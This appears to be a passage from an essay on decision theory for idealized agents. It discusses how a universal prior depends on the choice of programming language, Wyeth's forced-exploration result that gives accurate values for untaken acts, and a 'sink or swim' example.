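A universal prior gives an agent some grounds for assigning values to actions it doesn't take. The hypothesis that the note stays the same whoever picks it up seems to need a shorter program than the hypothesis that the dealer swaps it whenever someone reaches for it, so the first hypothesis should get more weight. But program length depends on the programming language. We could design a language in which the shortest programs describe universes that punish the agent for doing anything except taking the $5 note, and the resulting prior would still be universal. It is reasonable to call a language that favors the honest dealer more natural, but that is a further assumption.

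Experience can replace that assumption if the agent sometimes takes every act. Wyeth considers an environment that interferes with the agent's choices so that each act always has at least some fixed probability. If the agent's hypotheses can describe this interference, its estimates for all acts converge to their true values, and its choices become nearly optimal. He admits that this is "smuggling in a free exploration rate", which also prevents division by zero.

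Of these results, only this one derives accurate values for acts the agent wouldn't otherwise choose, and it does so by making the agent take them. The others make the values well defined, assume they are good enough, or leave them unconstrained. In sink or swim, occasionally pushing the agent into the water would let it see itself swim, but an agent that couldn't swim would drown the first time.
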